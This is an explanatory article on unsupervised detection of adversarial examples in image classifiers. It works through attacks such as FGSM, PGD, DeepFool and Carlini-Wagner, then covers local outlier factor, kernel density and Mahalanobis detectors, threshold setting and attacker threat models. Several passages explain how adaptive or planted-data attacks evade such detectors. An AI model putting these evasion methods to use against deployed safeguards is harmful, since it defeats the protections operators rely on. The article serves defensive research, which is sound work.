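# Detecting adversarial examples with local outlier factor and other unsupervised methods

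## Adversarial examples and the idea of detecting them from clean data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Clean data are inputs that no attacker has altered. An unsupervised detector keeps a reference set of clean inputs, or a statistical summary of one, and flags new inputs that fit poorly with it. One way to score that fit is local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the data are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours.

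Most of the research concerns image classifiers and often uses the same few image datasets: MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes).

### How a small change flips a label

To a classifier, an MNIST digit is a vector $x$ of 784 pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this vector through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the $i$-th layer as

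$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i F^{i-1}(x) + b^i),$$

where the matrix $A^i$ and the vector $b^i$ come from training and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits $Z(x)$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

The numbers a network computes at a layer are the input's features, or activations, at that layer. Detectors often compare inputs by their features rather than their raw pixels, because the later layers depend more on what a picture shows than on its exact pixel values.

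Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L(x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker instead changes the pixels of the image $x$ to raise the loss, with the weights fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and changing the pixels in those directions pushes the network towards a wrong label.

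Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label they had chosen. For every image they tried, on several networks, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, these perturbations reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still labelled correctly.

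"Small" needs a definition, and two are common. For a perturbation $\delta$ with one entry per pixel,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 2.8 (0.1 times the square root of 784). Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. In their 2017 tests, perturbations with a mean $L_2$ size of 0.169 were enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, that is a change of about 0.003 to each, which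 is less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

Researchers disagree about why such small perturbations are enough to change a classifier's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a single linear unit, which computes $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the result by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the result increases most when $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the result shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

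Goodfellow and colleagues then claim that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this claim directly and finds evidence against it. A network built from ReLU layers consists of many linear pieces, and the paper reports that the clean image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack works whichever explanation is right, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about any detector whose design depends on a theory of what adversarial examples are.

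### The attacks that tests use

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of the networks tested mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector that only looks for low-confidence predictions would therefore miss many of them. The method is fast, but it does not search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

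Projected gradient descent repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the permitted distance of $x$, take a small signed gradient step, pull the result back inside the permitted region if it has strayed out, and continue:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

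where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. They restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why the method became a standard test.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class. For a two-class linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest step to the boundary is exactly $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. For a real network, the attack treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then overshoots by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. The perturbations were around five times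 smaller on average than those of the fast gradient sign method, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet.

The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the trade-off between closeness and deception explicit. To push an image towards a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the target's logit with the largest of the others and falls until the target leads by $\kappa$, then stays constant. A search over the constant $c$ finds a workable balance between the two terms. With $\kappa = 0$, the image is only just classified as the target class. A larger $\kappa$ makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

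The confidence setting $\kappa$ matters for detection. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$ leave an image just over a decision boundary, where clean data may well be sparse. High-confidence adversarial images can lie much deeper inside the wrong class, so a detector that catches one kind may miss the other.

### From correct labels to rejection

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed fast gradient sign images into the training data, which cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained against the stronger projected gradient descent attack and kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, but only 46% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner wrote the same year that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that recent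 work had therefore turned to detecting and rejecting them.

Detecting an adversarial example seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to establish that the classifier's answer shouldn't be trusted. The system can then reject the input or pass it to a person. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, add that a detector can be useful even alongside a robust classifier. If the ordinary classifier and the robust one disagree, an operator will want to know whether an attack is the reason.

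Many early detectors were supervised. Their designers generated adversarial examples with known attacks and trained a second classifier to distinguish them from clean inputs. This can work very well on those attacks. A detector attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network caught simple attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, 99% of the time. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

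Unsupervised detectors are attractive because they learn from clean data alone, so their designers do not have to foresee the attack. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, judge that supervised detectors may do badly on kinds of anomaly missing from their training data, but that unsupervised ones are often less accurate and very sensitive to noise and corrupted data.

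It can be hard to tell whether a detector is supervised or unsupervised. Aldahdooh and colleagues list detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance as supervised because the published versions feed these scores to a classifier trained on attacks, although one can compute all three scores from clean data. Kernel density measures how densely clean points surround an input, local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input lies from a mean, given the spread of the data. Tuning on adversarial examples causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who picks the layer, the number of neighbours or the alarm threshold by checking which choice catches the most adversarial examples has used knowledge of the attack, even if the score is computed only from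 clean data.

Detecting adversarial examples from clean data also requires an assumption about where they lie. Szegedy and colleagues described them as occupying low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. If so, a measure of density should find them. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that two images a person cannot tell apart may correspond to completely different classes in a network's features. This could help a detector, since a change invisible in the pixels may be large in the features. However, Bulusu and colleagues write that the requirement of imperceptibility keeps an adversarial example on the data manifold, the region that ordinary images occupy. If so, its surroundings in pixel space may not be unusual, and detection depends on whether the chosen features separate it from clean inputs.

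### What the attacker knows

How well a detector works depends on how much the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three threat models, or sets of assumptions about the attacker. In all three, the attacker may know the classifier fully, but the models differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present and simply attacks the classifier. This is the least a detector should withstand.

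A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. The attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, craft images that evade it, and try them on the real system. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples built against one model to fool another. When a detector compares inputs with stored examples, those examples are a large part of what the attacker lacks.

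A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including the detector's parameters, and can use an adaptive attack to search for an image that fools both. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to get past all ten detectors they examined.

They also point out that the limited-knowledge test is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector already evades it, keeping the detector secret gives no protection.

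### Thresholds, error rates and rare attacks

A detector gives each input a score, for example one that is higher for more unusual inputs, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Clean data are enough to set the threshold. If 5% of the clean inputs held out from fitting the detector score above the threshold, about 5% of future clean inputs will trigger an alarm, provided that they resemble the held-out ones. The true positive rate, however, can be measured only against particular attacks, so a figure such as "90% detected" means little without the name of the attack and its settings. The rate also depends on which adversarial examples are counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues include only those that fooled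 the classifier.

AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores half of all adversarial inputs above every clean input but cannot tell the other half from clean data, while a second scores every adversarial input above exactly 75% of clean inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about half of the attacks and the second catches none. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

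Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, because attacks may be rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, a detector that flags 90% of adversarial inputs and 5% of clean ones catches 900 attacks. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its 50,850 alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, even though its AUROC would be unchanged.

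If the false positive rate falls to 1% and the detection rate stays at 90%, the detector raises 9,990 false alarms, and about 8% of all alarms are real. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one in 1,100 clean inputs.

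## How local outlier factor scores an input

In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) proposed local outlier factor as a way to find unusual records in databases, thirteen years before researchers coined the term "adversarial examples". Most earlier methods gave a yes-or-no answer, and a common test was whether a record lay far from most of the others. LOF instead gives each record a number based on a comparison with its own neighbours, so a gap that would be ordinary in a sparse region can count as unusual beside a dense one.

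### From distances to a ratio of densities

Let $x$ be a new input and $o$ a point in the reference set, both feature vectors, and let $d(x, o)$ be the distance between them (usually straight-line distance). The k-distance of a reference point, $d_k(o)$, is the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest other reference point. A small k-distance means that the reference points around $o$ are densely packed. The k nearest neighbours of $x$, written $N_k(x)$, are the reference points no farther from $x$ than the $k$-th nearest one. This set can contain more than $k$ points if some are tied in distance.

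The second step replaces plain distance with reachability distance:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(x, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\; d(x, o)\}.$$

The reachability distance of $x$ from $o$ is the larger of two distances: the distance between $x$ and $o$, and the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, called the k-distance of $o$. Using the k-distance as a floor suppresses noise. Among tightly packed points, small differences in distance are mostly due to chance in sampling, and without the floor, a point that landed very close to its neighbours would seem to have extremely dense surroundings. A larger $k$ smooths out more of this variation.

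The k-distance in this formula is that of the neighbour, not $x$. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly uses the k-distance of $x$. Since none of the k nearest neighbours is farther away than that, every reachability distance would equal the k-distance of $x$, and the formula would no longer smooth anything.

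Local reachability density is the inverse of the average reachability distance from $x$ to its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \mathrm{reach}_k(x, o)\right)^{-1}.$$

This is a density only in a loose sense, because it is an inverse distance rather than a count per unit of volume. It becomes infinite if the reference set holds more than $k$ identical copies of a point, since the average distance from each copy to its neighbours is then zero. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions in that case.

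The local outlier factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of $x$ itself:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}.$$

A score near 1 means the region around $x$ is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. A score well above 1 means it is much sparser. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the score unchanged, which is convenient for neural networks because the scale of their features can differ greatly between layers.

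### A worked example

Take eight reference points on a line: a tight group at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a loose group at 5, 6, 7 and 8. With $k = 2$, the quantities that a detector can compute in advance are these:

| Reference point | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | Average reachability distance | Local reachability density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 | 6.67 |
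| 0.1 | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 | 6.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 | 6.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 6, 7 | 2 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 5, 7 | 1 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 1 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 7, 6 | 2 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0.67 |

The row for 0.1 shows the smoothing. Both neighbours of this point are 0.1 away, but the neighbour at 0 has a k-distance of 0.2, so it counts as 0.2 away. This gives points at the edge and in the middle of a group the same density.

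Now score a query at 0.6. Its two nearest neighbours are 0.3 and 0.2, at distances 0.3 and 0.4. Both distances exceed the neighbours' k-distances (0.2 and 0.1), so they stand as they are:

$$\mathrm{lrd}(0.6) = \frac{1}{(0.3 + 0.4)/2} = \frac{1}{0.35} = 2.86, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(0.6) = \frac{6.67}{2.86} = 2.33.$$

A query at 9 has neighbours 8 and 7, at distances 1 and 2. The k-distance of 8 is 2, so the first reachability distance rises from 1 to 2, and the second is already 2:

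$$\mathrm{lrd}(9) = \frac{1}{(2 + 2)/2} = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(9) = \frac{0.67}{0.5} = 1.33.$$

The query at 9 scores lower than the query at 0.6, even though its average distance from its neighbours is more than four times as large (1.5 against 0.35). Points in the loose group are normally one unit apart, so a query one unit beyond the edge of that group is not very unusual. Points in the tight group are 0.1 units apart, and the query at 0.6 lies three times that distance beyond the edge. A query on the loose side would have to lie at 11, three units beyond the edge at 8, to score the same 2.33.

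No cut-off on plain average distance can reproduce this, because a cut-off low enough to flag the query at 0.6 would also flag the loose group, whose members have average distances of between 1 and 1.5 to their own neighbours. Breunig and colleagues make the same argument with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense one and a single point just outside the dense one. If every point in the loose cluster is farther from its nearest neighbour than the stray point is from the dense cluster, no setting of the older distance-based test can flag the stray point without also flagging members of the loose cluster.

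For a classifier, the clusters might be classes. If the features of one class are tightly packed and those of another are spread out, a single distance threshold would produce most of its false alarms in the spread-out class and miss small displacements from the compact one. LOF adjusts for this difference in density without requiring anyone to define the cluster boundaries.

### Scores inside and between clusters

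Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster score close to 1. "Deep" means that a point's k nearest neighbours all belong to the cluster, and so do the neighbours of those neighbours. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest reachability distances between members of the cluster, and let $\varepsilon = M/m - 1$. Then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon} \;\leq\; \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) \;\leq\; 1 + \varepsilon.$$

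The average reachability distance from $x$ to its neighbours lies between $m$ and $M$, so the density of $x$ lies between $1/M$ and $1/m$. The same holds for each neighbour. A ratio of two such densities therefore lies between $m/M$ and $M/m$, and so does the local outlier factor, which is an average of such ratios. These bounds also hold for a new input if its own reachability distances lie between $m$ and $M$.

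This bound is tighter when the points are more evenly spaced. Across a large cluster, $M$ is about the width of the whole cluster, so the bound is useless. A second theorem in the paper avoids this problem by using only the distances that enter the calculation, which are the reachability distances from $x$ to its neighbours and from those neighbours to their own neighbours. LOF is at least the smallest distance in the first group divided by the largest in the second, and at most the largest in the first divided by the smallest in the second. For the query at 0.6, this gives a range from 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 to 0.4/0.1 = 4, which contains the true value of 2.33.

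The theorem's range becomes very wide when the neighbours come from clusters of different density. A query at 3 has one neighbour in each group, at 5 and 0.3. The theorem places its score between 1 and 27, and the actual score is 8.6. The paper's third result narrows the range to between 6.5 and 12.9 by treating each cluster's share of the neighbours separately. A small move can also change the score abruptly. As a query moves down the line past 3.15, its second neighbour switches from 6 to 0.3, and its score jumps from about 1.6 to 8.9.

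The bound on cluster interiors also limits LOF's ability to detect adversarial examples, because it applies to any input in the interior, whatever its true class. If an attack moves the features of a truck into the middle of the airplane cluster, with ordinary spacing around them, the truck scores about 1, just as an airplane would. LOF can only detect attacks that leave the features somewhere sparser than their surroundings.

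### Scoring new inputs to a neural network

Breunig and colleagues ranked the members of one dataset against each other. A detector instead has to score inputs that were never in the dataset. A widely used Python library treats these as separate tasks: scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* uses "outlier detection" for the first, where the data may already contain outliers, and "novelty detection" for the second, where the stored data are supposed to be clean. (It also calls novelty detection "semi-supervised", although such a detector counts as unsupervised in the sense used here.)

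In outlier detection, a dense batch of unusual points can escape notice because the points are each other's neighbours. In novelty detection, new inputs never join the reference set, so an attacker cannot make an adversarial image look more normal by submitting a thousand nearly identical copies. This protection is lost if the attacker can add images to the reference set.

To build the detector, the designer chooses a layer, runs the clean reference images through the network and stores their features at that layer. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) uses 2,048 features per image from the last layer before the output of ResNet-101, a large image classifier. The detector computes the k-distance and local reachability density of every stored point once. When a new image arrives, the detector extracts the same features,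 finds the k nearest stored points and computes the image's local reachability density. The image's score is the average density of those neighbours divided by its own.

Szyc and colleagues also tried keeping a separate reference set for each class and scoring an image only against the class the network predicted. An adversarial example is then scored against the wrong class, which could help detect it if its features have not moved all the way into that class's cluster, but this method would still miss the truck in the middle of the airplane cluster.

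The next choice is the threshold, and no single value works for every dataset. In the original paper's test on German football players, the strongest outlier scored 1.87. The third strongest, at 1.67, was a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals, a modest total for a forward but one that no other goalkeeper matched. The top score was 6.0 in ice-hockey statistics and about 7 in colour histograms of television pictures. A detector therefore sets its threshold at a quantile of the scores of clean images.

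Those images have to be separate from the reference set. According to the scikit-learn guide, the novelty version gives wrong results on the points it has stored. In the example on the line, an isolated reference point added at 20 scores 8.33 when it is correctly compared with only the other points. If it is scored as a new point, it counts as its own nearest neighbour, so its own low density enters the average and the score falls to 4.67. A second reason applies when the reference set consists of the network's training images. The network may cluster these more tightly than new images, in which case even clean new images would tend to score above 1, and only a held-out sample would show by how much.

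A designer can repeat the procedure at several layers and combine the scores. If an image is flagged whenever any layer's score is above its threshold, the false alarms add up, so five layers with a 1% rate each can produce up to 5%. Taking the average or maximum score and setting one threshold from the combined scores of clean images avoids this. A plain average can still give too much influence to a layer whose scores vary widely, so it helps to first convert each score to its rank among that layer's scores for clean images.

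Szyc and colleagues used a weighted sum across layers and tuned the weights on samples of the unfamiliar data, which makes the detector partly supervised by the standard set out earlier. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 63.9% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and 65.9% when it used a separate reference set for each class. A Mahalanobis-distance detector flagged 53.8%. The CIFAR-100 images were ordinary photographs, not attacks.

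Their simpler version uses only the last layer and needs no weights. They describe it as having no hyperparameters (settings that the designer has to choose). However, they condensed the outputs of different networks into features in different ways, and they report that this choice affects how well the detector works.

### The number of neighbours

The choice of $k$ can determine whether the score works. In the example on the line, the query at 0.6 scores 2.33 with $k = 2$, 1.57 with $k = 3$, and exactly 1 with $k = 4$. The tight group has only four points, so each point's fourth neighbour is in the other group, almost five units away. Every k-distance becomes so large that the smoothing hides the gap between the query and the tight group.

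Breunig and colleagues treat $k$ as the smallest number of points a cluster must contain for other points to count as outliers relative to it. They recommend at least 10, because with smaller values some points score well above 1 by chance, even in uniform data. Values between 10 and 20 worked well on most of their datasets, and 20 is the suggested value in scikit-learn. Szyc and colleagues also used 20 and found that the exact value made a negligible difference on reference sets as large as theirs.

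The score can go up and down as $k$ grows. In one of the original tests, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, members of the smallest group were strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35, while members of the middle group became outliers only once $k$ reached 45. Breunig and colleagues therefore compute LOF over a range of $k$ and keep the maximum, so that a point that stands out over only part of that range still ranks high. Weka's Java implementation, *LOF*, does this for $k$ from 10 to 40 by default. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of clean inputs, so a detector that does this needs a threshold computed from maximum scores over the same range.

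The suggested upper limit on $k$ is the size of the largest group of nearby points that might all be outliers. A clean reference set contains no such group. The limit does matter if an attacker has planted points in the set, because a planted group with more than $k$ members can supply all $k$ nearest neighbours of an adversarial input.

### Cost and memory

Finding neighbours takes nearly all the computation. Breunig and colleagues sped this up with an index, a data structure that lets the search skip most of the stored points. The index worked very well in 2 and 5 dimensions but was losing its advantage at 10 and 20. For extremely high-dimensional data, they expected to have to compare each point with every other, which takes time that grows with the square of the number of points.

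Local outlier factor requires many distance calculations when it is applied to network features. If the reference set is the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images normally used for training, with 2,048 features each, preparing it requires calculating about 1.25 billion distances once. Each new image then requires another 50,000 distances, or about 100 million multiplications. Searching only the reference images in the predicted class cuts this to a tenth. Szyc and colleagues kept only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known data in most of their ImageNet experiments, to simplify the calculations.

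Once Breunig and colleagues had found the neighbours of every point, they needed only a table of distances, whose size does not depend on the number of features, and could set the data aside. A detector has to keep the features in memory to measure distances from new inputs. In the CIFAR-10 case, the features take up about 410 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a second layer of the same width doubles that. The k-distances and densities add only two numbers per image.

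### Feature bagging

An attack may disturb only some of a network's features. The others still contribute to every distance and can mask the disturbance. Distances also tend to become more similar in many dimensions, as *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* explains. To address this, Lazarevic and Kumar (2005), in *Feature bagging for outlier detection*, ran a detector many times on random subsets of the features and combined the results.

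*Detection of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Using Ensemble Techniques* (2023) sets out the steps. With $d$ features in total, each round draws a number between $d/2$ (rounded down) and $d - 1$ at random, picks that many features without repetition, and fits the detector to those features alone. With LOF as the detector and $T$ rounds, the final score can be the average:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{LOF}^{(t)}(x).$$

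Summing the scores ranks inputs in the same order as averaging them. PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, offers the maximum as an alternative. *Class FeatureBagging* in ELKI, a Java toolkit, allows only one type of detector across the rounds, because different types produce scores on incompatible scales. A hundred rounds that use three quarters of the features on average take about 75 times as much computing time as a single search.

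Lazarevic and Kumar reported "non-trivial improvements over the base algorithm" on synthetic and real datasets, but they did not test feature bagging against attacks on classifiers. It also probably doesn't solve the problem of drowned-out features. Suppose an attack visibly disturbs 10 of 2,048 features. An average round keeps about 1,536 features, of which 7 or 8 are disturbed, so the disturbance is as diluted as before. The mix of undisturbed features changes from round to round, and averaging the scores evens out their accidental effects. *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (2016) uses feature bagging for this purpose, to reduce the variance of the scores.

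Smaller subsets would dilute the disturbance less but usually miss it. *Random Subspace Mixture Models for Interpretable Anomaly Detection* (2021) uses low-dimensional subsets of a fixed size. If that size were 5, disturbed features would make up at least a fifth of any subset that contained one, but only about one subset in 41 would contain one. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) applies a related idea to adversarial examples, using random projections instead of subsets. A random projection typically mixes all the features into each new coordinate, so it leaves none out, but each coordinate carries only a small part of the disturbance.

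## Other density and neighbourhood scores

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed four detectors of adversarial examples that use scores other than the local outlier factor: kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and the agreement of neighbours' labels. Each makes a different assumption about where an attack moves an image's features, $\varphi(x)$. The eight points on a line from the LOF example help to compare the detectors, with the tight group (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) as one class and the loose group (5, 6, 7 and 8) as another.

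### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, centred a smooth bump on every training image of the class that the network predicts, and took the average height of the bumps at the new input:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the predicted class, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and the features come from the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. An image at distance zero contributes 1, one at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ contributes 0.02. The detector flags an input when $K(x)$ falls below a threshold. The paper also gives the score as a plain sum, which favours larger classes.

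If $\sigma$ is too small, there are gaps between the bumps, and clean inputs that fall into them seem abnormal. If it is too large, the bumps merge and the shape of the class disappears. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the value that makes the training data most likely, which requires only clean data. For this calculation, each bump has to be rescaled to a total volume of one, because otherwise the best $\sigma$ would be infinite. Each training point also has to be scored without its own bump, because otherwise the best $\sigma$ would be zero.

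One bandwidth may not suit every class. On the line with $\sigma = 1$, the query at 0.6 scores 0.81 in the tight class. The clean point at 6 scores only 0.25 against the other members of the loose class, so no common threshold can flag the query without also flagging the clean point. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the query's score drops to 0.00003, while members of the tight class score at least 0.13 against each other, but the clean point's score drops to about $10^{-44}$. A separate threshold for each class would solve the problem here, because with $\sigma = 1$ the tight class's own members score at least 0.95 and the query scores 0.81. It wouldn't help with differences in density inside a class, which LOF can handle.

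Feinman and colleagues assume that an attack pushes an image off the data manifold, so its features leave the true class and move towards the wrong one without quite reaching it. They tracked this on a few MNIST digits using the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. The density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the predicted label changed.

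Feinman and colleagues also acknowledge that the score may fail when the features end up very near the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner found something like this on CIFAR-10. When they computed the closest adversarial example to each test image, it had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had reported a lower density for 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner images on the same dataset, but they used a version of the attack that limits the number of altered pixels, and their perturbations were large, with a mean $L_2$ size of 2.70. To cover the cases that density misses, they added a second score, which measures how much the network's output varies when random units are switched off.

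The kernel density score is closely related to a simpler one. When $\sigma$ is small compared with the distances between points, the nearest training image contributes almost the whole sum, and

$$-\log K(x) \approx \frac{r_1(x)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log |X_t|,$$

where $r_1(x)$ is the distance to that image. In this case, a threshold on the density is roughly a threshold on the distance to the nearest neighbour. Carlini and Wagner likewise describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's features.

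### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest neighbourhood score is $r_k(x)$, the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th nearest point of the reference set. It requires no labels, no bandwidth and no assumption about the shape of a class. It is also a density estimate in disguise. With $N$ reference points in $m$ dimensions, the density around $x$ is roughly

$$\frac{k}{N\,V_m\,r_k(x)^m},$$

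where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius one. A larger distance therefore always means a lower estimated density. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to stray reference points: with $k = 1$, a single stray point beside an adversarial input is enough to make the input look normal, whereas with $k = 20$ it would take twenty.

A detector that uses this score assumes that adversarial inputs lie farther from the clean data than new clean inputs do, and it applies the same threshold everywhere. Like the cut-off on average distance in the LOF example, it can't flag the query at 0.6 without also flagging the loose class.

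Some detectors use cosine distance instead of straight-line distance:

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two feature vectors $u$ and $v$. If all vectors are first rescaled to length one, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbours. Rescaling turns the vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) into the same point, so the detector misses any attack that changes only the length of a feature vector.

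*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack that changes an image by at least a set $L_2$ distance without changing the classifier's label. The resulting images are far from normal, though they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. A cosine nearest-neighbour detector never flags them, possibly because the features have to keep roughly the same direction for the label to stay the same. The paper reports that a Mahalanobis detector does catch them if the attack isn't designed to evade it. It also found that a per-class detector seemed to withstand the attack only because its threshold had been set on the data used to fit it, and that the detector's real false positive rate was 77%.

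### Mahalanobis distance from class means

All the scores so far require the detector to keep individual clean inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced them with a summary. Their detector models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. With $N$ training images,

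$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (\varphi(x_i) - \mu_c)(\varphi(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top,$$

and the score of a new input is

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(\varphi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x) - \mu_c).$$

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean, so a strongly negative score is a sign of an unusual input.

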